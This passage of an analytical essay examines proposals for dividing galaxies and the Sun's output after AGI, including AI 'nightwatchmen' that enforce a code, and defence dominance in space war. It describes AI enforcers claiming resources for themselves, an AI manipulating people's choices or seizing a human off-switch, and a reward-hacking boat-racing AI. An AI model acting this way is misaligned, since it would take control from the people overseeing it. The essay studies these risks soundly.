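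1 / (1,000 × world population)

of all accessible resources. Together these claims add up to a thousandth of everything, ten times the human share in Shulman and Bostrom's proposal. With ten galaxies per person, each claim would be worth a hundredth of a galaxy, and 100 people could pool their claims and settle a galaxy of their own.

If there are G reachable galaxies and N people, it takes 1,000N/G people to claim one. The table uses a population of 8.2 billion.

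| Source of the count | Galaxies within reach | Galaxies per person | People needed to claim one |
|---|---|---|---|
| kh | about 80 billion (implied) | 10 | 100 |
| Ord | 20 billion | 2.4 | 410 |
| Armstrong and Sandberg, probes at 99% of light speed | 4.13 billion | 0.5 | 2,000 |
| The same, at 80% | 762 million | 0.09 | 11,000 |
| The same, at 50% | 116 million | 0.01 | 71,000 |

kh's count is about four times Ord's and far above the others. Even so, the population of a small city could claim a galaxy on the lowest estimate, so the error does little harm to the proposal. It does more harm to the idea, which kh also mentions, that each person might design the starting conditions of a whole galaxy. On all of Armstrong and Sandberg's counts there are fewer galaxies than people.

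kh holds that an AI transition would be a massive failure if it left people with less than the minimum, and that the minimum would already be enough for an AGI-free galaxy. A promise of such a galaxy is therefore close to a necessary condition of success. The argument assumes that people now alive have much stronger claims than people or minds who might replace them. kh calls the opposite view tragically wrong but does not argue against it, and the hedonist would deny that leaving people with less than the minimum was a failure.

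Giving everyone an equal claim is also a political choice. *If the stars were given out today* calculates what people would get if Ord's 20 billion galaxies were divided in proportion to present wealth. Someone with a billionth of the world's wealth would receive 20 galaxies, and someone with no wealth would receive none.

Many owners might not know what to do with their share. In the discussion of *Sanctuary for Humans*, one reader asked how somebody who thinks the stars are fake could sensibly direct most of a galaxy's resources. Another answered that people should start with some say over the resources rather than complete control, and that they would have an unimaginable amount of time to become competent.

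### An AI that keeps AI out

Somebody must stop the inhabitants from building AGI. kh gives this job to an AI and expects that it would have to stay more capable than the inhabitants forever. "AGI-free" therefore means only that AI takes no part in human life beyond enforcing the ban.

The ban is hard to define because people might add one device after another to their brains until the devices did most of the thinking, or copy a brain into a computer. kh would like humans to be able to become vastly more intelligent, provided they did it slowly and thoughtfully, but doubts that anyone can write a rule in advance that would allow this. The enforcer would instead have to make many subtle judgements. These would give it a great deal of influence over how humanity develops, although it is supposed to have almost none. It would also have to improve as the inhabitants became more intelligent, and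 each improvement would risk changing its aims.

The arrangement would need a yearly risk of failure below about 7 in 10 trillion to have an even chance of lasting a trillion years. For a 1,000-year ban, the limit would be about 7 in 10,000. kh offers a ban of 100 or 1,000 years as an alternative, partly because its definition of AI would have to make sense only for that long. This version looks much more achievable, but when the ban expired, the inhabitants would have to decide about AGI without having experienced it or knowing how it had turned out elsewhere.

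The enforcing AIs might also develop interests of their own and claim most of the galaxy. kh replies that this worry fits badly with the belief that a self-improving Claude would run the whole universe well. That is a fair answer to people who hold the belief, but not to people who distrust the AI both as an enforcer and as a ruler.

kh considers letting the AIs do more, such as preventing unwanted deaths, supplying textbooks or acting as wardens of a democratic system. Each would make life in the galaxy safer or easier. But each would also change human life greatly, and kh thinks people should take time to consider such changes before making them. A warden of democracy would face a further difficulty if the inhabitants wanted a different system.

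### Consent and the way back

kh wants existing AIs to have as little influence as possible on people's thinking before they choose. Manipulation would be forbidden, and if it had already happened, somebody should reverse it as far as possible. Ideally, the person asked would be the one who existed before AGI. An AI that could persuade people to sign away their property, as Lermen warned in *On owning galaxies*, could talk them out of a right to move just as easily.

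No procedure can fully secure a choice that is both informed and uninfluenced by AI. Consulting a person's earlier self would require a reconstruction, which an AI would presumably have to make. Recording everyone's answer now would avoid that, but people today have little idea what they would be accepting or refusing. After living alongside AI for ten years, they would know far more, but AI would have had that time to shape their opinions.

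Another version would let each person split into two copies, one of whom moves while the other stays. Nobody would have to give up either life altogether, and if everyone agreed to split, nobody would be missing from the new Earth. But many people might not want to be copied, and the copy who moved would still be cut off from everything outside.

The choice would also bind children born in kh's galaxy, who never made it and could not leave or learn what was outside. Nozick and Alexander relied on a right to leave. A border that let people out but kept outside influence out would respect the children's freedom better. Such a border could not rely on the expansion of space, which blocks travel in both directions. It would also have to hide the outside world from those who stayed while telling them enough to make leaving a real choice.

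### No rescue, and many separate humanities

kh would have outsiders do nothing even if the inhabitants became fascist, ran a vast torture operation or were about to kill themselves with an engineered pathogen. This raises again the problem of abuse inside a self-governing community, except that here no one could reach the victims. *AI 2040*, by contrast, proposes a space plan that would prohibit torture and slavery, though it acknowledges that defining them precisely might take a superintelligence. kh's galaxy would already contain a powerful AI, so forbidding it to stop even a deadly pathogen is a choice to limit AI's role even if people die as a result.

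That decision could make the galaxy's history much shorter. If its people had a 1% chance of destroying themselves each century, they would have a 50% chance of lasting about 7,000 years. kh's claim that a future with such a galaxy would be at least meaningfully good assumes that humanity can avoid destroying itself for a long time without AI.

Having several separate galaxies would raise the chance that at least one survived. If each had a 10% chance, and their fates were independent, ten of them would raise it to 65%. But one reader of the proposal feared that humanity would split into a million or a billion galaxies according to exactly how much contact with AI each person wanted. The reader valued human unity and would rather shield people from unwanted AI within a shared society. kh also believes that people need others around them to think and value well, which favours a few large settlements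 over thousands of galaxies with 410 founders each.

### A promise that kh expects to fail

kh gives less than a 1% chance to a future in which every living person controls resources on this scale. The expected reason for failure is that AI companies will create AIs with alien aims that take power from humanity. If somebody does start a process of rapid self-improvement, kh thinks the option of an AGI-free life will not survive it, and that having aimed to preserve the option will hardly improve the odds. kh also accepts that an AI able to keep the promise would probably be able to offer people something better.

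The proposal is therefore mostly a test for people who build AI, meant to make them picture one specific, difficult task that their system would have to perform correctly for trillions of years. Pleasant behavior in familiar situations and thoughtful essays on ethics are little evidence that an AI could do this. The test is useful because leaving one galaxy alone is such a small request. If a company cannot explain why its AI would do that, it has not explained why anyone should trust the AI with the other galaxies. But a company could pass the test only by argument, because nobody can watch an AI for trillions of years before deciding whether to trust it.

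kh would rather ban AI, make other technologies safer and let humans gradually become superintelligent together. People alive now could have themselves frozen and keep their claims until then. Under that plan, humans would not need an AI's permission to keep a galaxy.

### Rent from the Sun

Giving people an income would not require anybody to move. It would help people with little savings, who may be unable to support themselves if AGI takes their jobs, according to Trammell and Ho's *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026). Under *Splitting the Sun Equally*, each of nine billion people would own an equal fraction of the Sun's output. By Ord's figures, that is about 4.4 × 10¹⁶ watts each, or 3,700 times the power that all of humanity now controls.

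People could collect up to their own share of sunlight for free. Anyone who collected more would have to rent from others, and a registry would match them with the cheapest share available and bill them, perhaps $283 due within 30 days. The essay compares this to the payments Alaskans receive from oil. Cheating would be difficult because solar panels are hard to hide. But the scheme seems to need a single government for the whole Solar System, and employers might demand cheap sunlight as a condition of a job.

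The author worries that the rules would slow the growth of solar power while most sunlight is still going to waste. But rent would be close to zero in those years. If collectors caught 10% of the light, nine out of ten slices would be unrented and their owners would keep undercutting each other, so the early burden would be mainly paperwork. The same competition means that people would receive almost nothing until collectors surrounded most of the Sun, and the author does not expect the scheme to be very useful this century. Anyone who loses a job to AI before then would need some other income.

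The basic scheme also doesn't protect Earth's sunlight, so the author suggests heavy fees for blocking the light of inhabited planets. The scheme would not cover other stars. The author welcomes this because it would encourage settlement there and make extinction less likely, but it would also let large energy users escape the rent. One reader suggested that people commit their slices directly to projects such as a colony at Alpha Centauri, since the amounts are too large for anyone to spend on themselves.

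### Claims for later generations

If the nine billion slices were fixed, people born later would have to inherit one or go without. If the government redivided the sunlight as the population grew, digital people could copy themselves to collect more slices. kh's option belongs to people alive now, so it also makes no provision for those born later.

*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* (2026) proposes leaving most of space unallocated. People would divide everything within 1,000 light years now, and some later competition or civic process would assign each further 1,000-light-year shell. The first sphere contains only about 2 × 10⁻²² of the reachable volume, so later generations could still decide how to allocate almost all of it. Readers pointed out that people might clone themselves before each round. The essay's author replied that all the clones could count as one claimant.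 Under that rule, the two copies in kh's alternative version would share one claim.

The plan would also forbid people to sell their shares. After the Soviet Union collapsed, ordinary Russians received shares in state companies, and many sold them cheaply to the few people who ended up controlling those companies. Selling a galaxy could be worse, because people with more energy can live longer. The owner of one galaxy might live only a thousandth as long as the owner of a thousand. This is a good reason to protect people from selling everything, but a complete ban would also prevent them from trading claims on distant galaxies for the whole Milky Way.

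### The treaty of 1494

*Carving up the future* (2026) warns against dividing space before people understand it. Columbus returned from his first voyage in March 1493. Within 15 months, Spain and Portugal had negotiated a treaty that divided the non-Christian world between them along a line, which is why Brazilians speak Portuguese today. The two countries had no maps, only accounts of a single voyage to the Caribbean, and Europeans did not yet agree that Columbus had found a new continent.

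According to the essay, a division of the future could take 15 days. Governments might agree on it at an international convention or in a secret deal with AI companies, or a company might settle much of it by handing control to its own AI. Any moral mistake in the terms could spread widely. *The most important thing we'll ever do* notes that people owned slaves and beat children for much of history, and that people today are probably making similar errors. Settlers could copy those errors irreversibly throughout the universe, it warns. Digital minds would have no part in a division made before they existed, just as the people of the Americas had no part in the treaty.

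*Carving up the future* says it is much too soon to divide even the Solar System, but its author expects that powerful people may try anyway. They will be short of time, so they may borrow language that others already drafted, as the framers of the US Constitution borrowed from John Locke. The author would start by ruling out outcomes that nearly everyone opposes, such as immortal sadistic dictators, forced immortality, and minds designed to lie about whether they are suffering.

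Such a draft could include a human refuge without repeating the mistake of 1494, because reserving the Solar System would leave practically the whole endowment undecided. People who were sure of a home would also have less reason to rush decisions about the rest. kh's galaxy would leave nearly as much undecided, but a permanent ban and a sealed border would fix how its inhabitants lived. Waiting is also risky, because a country or company that seized the Solar System's unclaimed resources first might become strong enough to dictate every later division. A promise to keep Earth for humans would then depend on whether anyone could stop that country or company from breaking it.

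## Enforcing a division across space, 2026

A division of space would not need an enforcer if aggressors could not win. Drexler hoped that AI would lead to defence dominance, where holding territory requires far fewer resources than seizing it. If defence dominance held between galaxies, humans might keep a galaxy without relying on anyone's goodwill. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that it does in the November 2025 essay *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*. Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours later worked through the argument and its numbers.

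### War between two galaxies

In a thought experiment, one civilisation attacks another 2.5 million light years away, about the distance between the Milky Way and Andromeda. Each uses all the energy of its own galaxy and has nothing useful left to invent, and neither can break the known laws of physics.

Laser beams would arrive without warning, because no signal can outrun light. Wiblin says a galaxy might direct 10³⁵ watts at a planet, which is about a four-hundredth of the Milky Way's output on Ord's figures. Blowing Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, so the beam would do it in a millisecond. Wiblin says a few microseconds, which does not fit the numbers he gives. But an attacker 2.5 million light years away sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to get there. Stars and planets move predictably enough to hit, but a habitat that changes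 its speed by 1 kilometre a second could be 17 light years from where the attacker expected it. If the attacker widened the beam to cover the whole galaxy, it would be about a ten-billionth as strong as sunlight on Earth.

The attacker could instead launch projectiles at close to the speed of light, where the impact alone would destroy almost anything. These can carry sensors and steer towards a moving habitat. At 90% of light speed, however, light from the launch reaches the defender more than a quarter of a million years before the projectile does. A defender who notices the projectile only once it is inside the galaxy may still have decades or centuries to respond. Lasers can then blind its sensors and boil off part of its surface, which pushes it sideways. Because space is mostly empty, a projectile that misses its target will probably never hit anything else.

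An invasion fleet has to slow down when it arrives. Its exhaust would be visible for thousands of years, and carrying fuel for braking greatly increases the mass it must launch. A rocket that must weigh ten times its payload to reach a certain speed must weigh a hundred times its payload if it also has to stop. Any invaders who survived would face an enemy with all its industry close by, while their own supplies were millions of light years away.

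A careful defender would therefore take its stars apart and use the hydrogen to fuel billions of habitats on irregular orbits. Millidge compares attacking such a civilisation to "trying to punch holes in a fog". The defender would also need sensors throughout the galaxy and hidden weapons for retaliation. It would have to hunt down any self-copying machines that slipped in, because an enemy factory inside the galaxy would not face the long delays. If the defender did all this, the attacker would almost certainly use more resources than it could gain, so even an AI that wanted only paperclips would make more of them by staying in its own galaxy.

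Dispersal may already help defenders in Earth orbit. Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine is making space a defensive domain* argues that constellations of thousands of satellites are shifting the advantage there towards defence.

### Errors in the physics

*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an unsigned review of Millidge's essay, makes nine objections but finds that the conclusion probably survives. The most important concerns the lasers. A beam of light spreads as it travels, and the radius of the spot it makes is

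r = 1.22 λL / D,

where λ is the wavelength, L the distance and D the width of the mirror. Millidge assumed that mirrors about 1,000 kilometres wide could concentrate a beam on a spot a few hundred kilometres across. With a wavelength of a thousandth of a millimetre, the spot would actually have a radius of about 29 million kilometres. The review overcorrects and asks for a mirror at least 10¹⁴ metres wide. Its own formula gives about 10¹¹ metres for a 300-kilometre spot, or two-thirds of the distance from Earth to the Sun.

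The review also points out that lasers spread across a galaxy could not act as one giant mirror during a battle, because synchronising signals would take thousands of years to reach them.

These corrections make scattered habitats safer, but they don't protect a planet. If the attacker pointed a vast number of separate, unsynchronised 1,000-kilometre mirrors at Earth, with the same total power, the light would still be nearly 30 billion times as strong as sunlight. It would deliver enough energy to blow Earth apart in about six hours. A wider beam would also need less accurate aim.

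Deflecting projectiles is harder than Millidge suggested. The review considers one that weighs a million tonnes and is an hour away at the speed of light. To make it miss by 100 kilometres, a defender would have to push it sideways at 25 metres a second, which the review estimates would take 10²⁰ joules. The Sun gives off that much in a quarter of a microsecond, so the amount would be negligible for a civilisation with a whole galaxy. Humanity would have to deliver as much energy as it uses in three months, in little more than an hour.

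Two of the other objections concern hiding. Millidge suggested sheltering habitats behind black holes, but the black holes' gravity would bend light towards them. Scattered habitats give off as much total waste heat as a crowded settlement, so an attacker could detect them, although it would see only where they used to be.

The review's last objection matters most for a human share. Millidge assumed two civilisations of equal strength, and the review says this makes the result circular.

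### A small holder beside a stronger one

Humans live on one planet, and an enemy could predict its orbit billions of years ahead. Wiblin stresses that humans are about as vulnerable as they could be. He thinks they could put backups of their civilisation on random orbits around the Sun within 1,000 years, but AIs far stronger than humans might appear much sooner.

Equality can also disappear quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. If they start at the same size, the American economy is nine times as large after ten years. Intelligence may matter more than size. In the discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a commenter said they would still be scared of a superintelligence on Earth even if they controlled a swarm of solar collectors with the help of AGI.

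A simple calculation shows how strong defence dominance would have to be. Suppose an attacker must spend k units to overcome each unit that the defender spends. A party with a share s of all resources could hold out against everyone else combined only if

k > (1 − s) / s.

For a party with a 0.01% share, k would have to be about 10,000, and for a party with one of Ord's 20 billion galaxies, about 20 billion.

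An attacker who only wants resources would give up much sooner. If the owners devote a fraction f of their galaxy to defence, conquering it uses up kf galaxies' worth of resources and gains at most 1 − f. If k is 1,000, devoting about a thousandth of the galaxy to defence would make conquest a loss. One human galaxy among billions could therefore be safe from anyone who only wanted its matter, but not from an attacker determined to stop what its inhabitants were doing, whatever resources that took. Wiblin makes a similar exception for attackers driven by ideology. A civilisation that cared only about preventing suffering might be such an attacker.

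The defence Millidge describes also suits humans badly. Most people who want a human galaxy presumably want planets with skies and seas, which are the easiest targets. AIs would probably have to run the lasers and sensors, because the attackers would be much cleverer than any human. Defence dominance would then protect the AIs that controlled the defences, whether or not they kept serving humans.

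It also favours whoever arrives first. Wiblin concludes that a settlement phase of a few million years would largely determine who owns what from then on. Reserving a share for humans would therefore require some agreement about ownership before the first probes left.

### Tickets to the galaxies

*AI 2040* contains the most detailed proposal for such an agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, Ryan Greenblatt and four others wrote the scenario, which the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published in July 2026. They offer it as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China slow AI development together, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The rules for space are in an epilogue and a supplement. According to Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, the team kept them out of the main text because a discussion of which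 kind of auction to use for galaxies might put off policymakers in Washington.

Each person would receive a claim to about a ten-billionth of everything within reach, or two galaxies by Ord's count. This is roughly 800 times the minimum kh proposed. People could sell their claims for assets on Earth, perhaps after a waiting period. One version would release a tenth of the resources at once, another tenth after a century and another after a millennium. The epilogue also describes a plan to give 10% of resources to people who had behaved altruistically.

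Releasing resources in stages would give later generations some say. But if each wait were ten times as long as the one before, the last tenth would become available only after ten billion years. By then, about four-fifths of the galaxies now within reach would be too far away to reach, unless someone had already settled them and was holding them in trust.

*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects to the sale of claims and also warns that people will try to get as rich as possible before superintelligence arrives if they expect their wealth at that point to determine how many galaxies they get. They may take reckless risks and fight any safety measure that delays their gains. The supplement anticipates part of this objection by warning that people would jockey for position if they expected a division based on bargaining power. The critic argues that rewarding altruism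 wouldn't help much because people could easily fake it.

I think the worry about sales is well founded. With a third of their $16 trillion, billionaires could offer about $650 for each living person's claim, and many people might prefer the money now to two galaxies they will never see. Competition among buyers could push the price up, and a waiting period would give people time to learn what a galaxy is worth. Without either, an equal division could soon leave most humans with no share.

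Unequal power among governments is another problem. In Alexander's account, each country would probably either give its AIs its own values or let companies and individuals choose them, and the AIs would then bargain over conflicts. A dictatorship could acquire galaxies through this bargaining and might rule far more people than have ever lived. The rules against torture and slavery would limit what it did there but would not require it to hold elections.

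### An AI on every probe

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (August 2026) examines how to enforce any such division. On Earth, police and courts mostly act after a crime. But if an aggressor conquered an occupied galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and each would rather strengthen its own defences than use resources to punish the culprit. Kevin Kohler, whom Forethought cites, notes that empires on Earth have held together when messages took up to about three months. A message from Andromeda would take ten million times as long.

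Defence dominance would make conquest rare, but it would also make it hard to stop a star system that was doing something terrible. Forethought worries about three dangers in particular:

- Settlers might waste the energy of whole stars to make their probes slightly faster, because whoever reached a galaxy first could keep it.
- Someone might trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Damon Binder puts the chance that this is possible to do deliberately at about 25%.
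- A cruel or misguided civilisation might create suffering on an enormous scale.

A human galaxy could suffer from the first two even if every neighbour respected its borders. With billions of galaxies slowly diverging in culture, some system would almost certainly go wrong.

Forethought takes its solution from a passing suggestion in AI 2040's supplement. Every probe that left the Solar System would carry a superintelligent AI, called a nightwatchman after Nozick's minimal state. In the new colony, the AI would enforce a short universal code that protected property and forbade anyone to destroy the universe or create astronomical suffering. People could otherwise govern themselves as they liked.

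The nightwatchman would have to remain stronger than everyone else in the colony, including any AIs they built. It would watch large industrial sites for signs of superweapons, and it would need some way to check how people were using their computers, because these could simulate suffering minds. No fast, self-copying probe could leave without another nightwatchman aboard. The first nightwatchman would have to go with the first probe capable of winning a race for territory, because one sent later might never catch up, or might find the colony too strong to control.

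A nightwatchman could also enforce contracts. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to use some of his resources to make hedonium, and in return Andy in the Andromeda galaxy runs copies of Earl. From Earth, a computer running copies of Earl might look the same as one making hedonium. If Andy cheats, Earl may keep his side of the bargain for two million years before he finds out. A nightwatchman in Andromeda could inspect Andy's computers and make him keep his side, if the two had agreed to this in advance.

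This would help humans who wanted to trade distant galaxies for the Milky Way. They could sell their claims to those galaxies on condition that nobody was tortured there, and an inspector would already be in place to check. The nightwatchman might also collect taxes for public goods, although Forethought is less sure about this.

### How often a nightwatchman could fail

Forethought wants the nightwatchmen to be reliable enough that the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, is well below one. If each of Ord's 20 billion galaxies contained a hundred billion settled star systems, the chance that any one nightwatchman would ever fail would have to be far below 1 in 2 × 10²¹. No computer system today is nearly that reliable, but Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and mathematically verified software could eventually achieve it.

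If all the nightwatchmen were identical, a single flaw could leave every colony unprotected or threatened by a malfunctioning nightwatchman. Engineers could reduce this danger by using several designs, but each new design is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose every design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, independent of the others.

| | One design everywhere | Ten designs, each in a tenth of all systems |
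|---|---|---|
| Chance that every system is unprotected | 1% | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Chance that at least one system is unprotected | 1% | 9.6% |

Ten designs are better if a flaw endangers only the systems that use it, but a single design is better if one rogue system can destroy the universe. Humans living in one galaxy would have a 1% chance of a faulty nightwatchman with either approach, so their safety would depend more on testing its design than on using different designs elsewhere.

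Forethought acknowledges that surveillance is another drawback, and some people would value a future under permanent observation less, however safe it was. Forethought suggests watching some things less closely than others. A few people evading galactic taxes would do little harm, whereas monitoring for vacuum decay would have to be almost perfect. The nightwatchmen could also switch themselves off once the expansion of space had separated the galaxies, since a disaster in one could no longer reach another. On some theories of cosmology, most lives would come after that point, but nobody would then be left to prevent suffering inside a galaxy.

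Forethought would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. It doesn't think people should trust any present government with such powers, because technology that can find terrorists can also find dissidents. It expects engineers will eventually be able to build provably secure AI systems with exactly defined tasks.

A proof of this kind can show that software meets its specification, but not that the specification matches what people wanted. A rule against taking another party's galaxy may be fairly easy to specify, but a rule against astronomical suffering would require a definition of suffering that covered kinds of minds nobody has yet imagined.

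### Who may rewrite the code

The nightwatchmen would also fix a set of rules for a very long time. Forethought points out that no government has ever been able to make its laws permanent, and considers this a good thing. A code that was too broad or too hard to change could prevent moral progress, but people would find ways around one that was too narrow and might rewrite one that was too easy to change.

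Forethought would let legitimate authorities send updates to the nightwatchmen. For instance, everyone might vote to add a prohibition, or a scientist might discover a new way to destroy the universe that every nightwatchman had to look out for. Forethought expects few updates about new dangers, because people will probably have learned most of the relevant physics before they leave the Solar System. AI 2040's supplement discusses votes and markets as ways to decide which acts are harmful enough to ban.

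A vote could be as dangerous to humans as an invasion. Digital minds might greatly outnumber them, and if a majority could add prohibitions to the code, it could perhaps forbid anyone to keep a galaxy for inefficient biological life. Humans would be safer if no majority could change the rule that protected their property. But the more firmly the code protected them, the harder it would be to correct the original division if it turned out to be unjust.

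Distance would limit voting too. By Ord's figures, settlers could send a message home from only about 2 billion of the 20 billion galaxies within reach. Settlers in the other 18 billion could receive the original code and perhaps some early amendments, but their votes would never reach Earth, so everyone can take part in a decision only while most people still live fairly close together.

Several writers would therefore make the first commitments temporary or easy to amend. MacAskill lists explicitly temporary commitments among the ways to keep options open. Avi Parrack long opposed serious space governance for fear of lock-in and tyranny, but now thinks defence dominance is not enough to prevent catastrophe. Parrack suggests locking in definitions of "catastrophe" and "tyranny" only softly, so that people could amend them later.

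A reader of *A nightwatchman on every probe* wanted experiments as well as reflection. Governments could increase each person's resources tenfold, see what went wrong, and repeat, instead of giving everybody a ten-billionth of the reachable universe at once. About seven more steps would bring people to an equal share of the Sun's output. This seems a sensible way to find faults in the rules while everyone is still close enough to fix them. But it can't test how a nightwatchman would behave when nobody could correct it.

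### Keeping the same goals for a trillion years

A nightwatchman might have to follow its code for longer than the stars have existed. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that an institution run by AIs could pursue the same goals for millions and plausibly trillions of years, if it were powerful enough to defend itself. Human institutions drift because their members die and their successors interpret old documents differently. An AI can be copied exactly, and its copies can check each other for damage. If the institution needed to know what its founders had meant, it might consult stored simulations of their minds.

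Error correction is very effective against random damage. Suppose an institution keeps several copies of its goals, each with a one-in-a-million chance of corruption every day. Each night it compares the copies and restores any that disagree with the majority. With three copies, two would be corrupted on the same day about once in a billion years. With five, the chance of three being corrupted on the same day at any point in a trillion years would be about 0.4%.

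The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently and that the original was right. If the original goals contained a mistake, the institution would preserve it just as reliably. Error correction keeps the words of an instruction unchanged, but an AI could still interpret them in a way that nobody intended.

Something similar has already happened with much simpler systems. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), OpenAI described an AI it trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for a high score. The researchers wanted it to win races, but the game gave points for hitting targets along the course. The AI found a lagoon where it could keep circling and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat kept catching fire and crashing into others, yet the AI scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

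One game is little evidence of how often a future system would fail, especially if engineers had verified that system mathematically. But a nightwatchman that pursued its goal in an unintended way could do far more damage than a virtual boat. If it had to make certain that nobody ever triggered vacuum decay, it might decide that the safest policy was to ban industry, or even humans, from the human galaxy.

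### Strong enough to protect, strong enough to take

AI 2040 would give AIs a similar role on Earth. In Alexander's account, people hand over what he calls the sovereignty layer of government once they are very sure the AIs are trustworthy. Presidents and party leaders still make everyday policy, but AIs have the final say over weapons and would refuse to help with a coup or an unprovoked nuclear launch. The AIs would protect ordinary people against their rulers, but if the AIs themselves became a threat, no ruler could stop them.

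Any guarantor of a human share must be able to defeat every party that might take the share, so it could also take the share itself. Making the guarantor weak enough for humans to overpower would not solve this, because the AIs it was supposed to restrain could then overpower it too.

Several guarantors might watch one another. Perhaps they would respect a human galaxy for the reason Assadi gives, that each would fear being the next to lose its property. But they could also agree to divide the human share among themselves, and humans could not stop them. Humans might instead keep a switch that disabled the guarantor. The other parties would then have to trust humans not to disable the guarantor and seize more than their share, and a clever enough AI might get hold of the switch before humans could use it.

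A party should accept a flawed guarantor if doing so lowers its overall chance of losing its share, counting the chance that the guarantor itself takes it. Humans who live beside far stronger AIs might have a 90% chance of losing their share without a guarantor, so one with a 10% chance of turning on them would be a great improvement. For an AI that could easily defend itself, the chance of loss without a guarantor might be one in a million. That AI would be foolish to accept the same guarantor, and humans could not force it to.

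Agreement is easier before anyone has gained a lead, while every party has a serious chance of losing. Humans could also still inspect the guarantor's design then and refuse to build it. But they would have to judge it with the methods for checking AIs available at the time, and before anyone had governed a settled star system.
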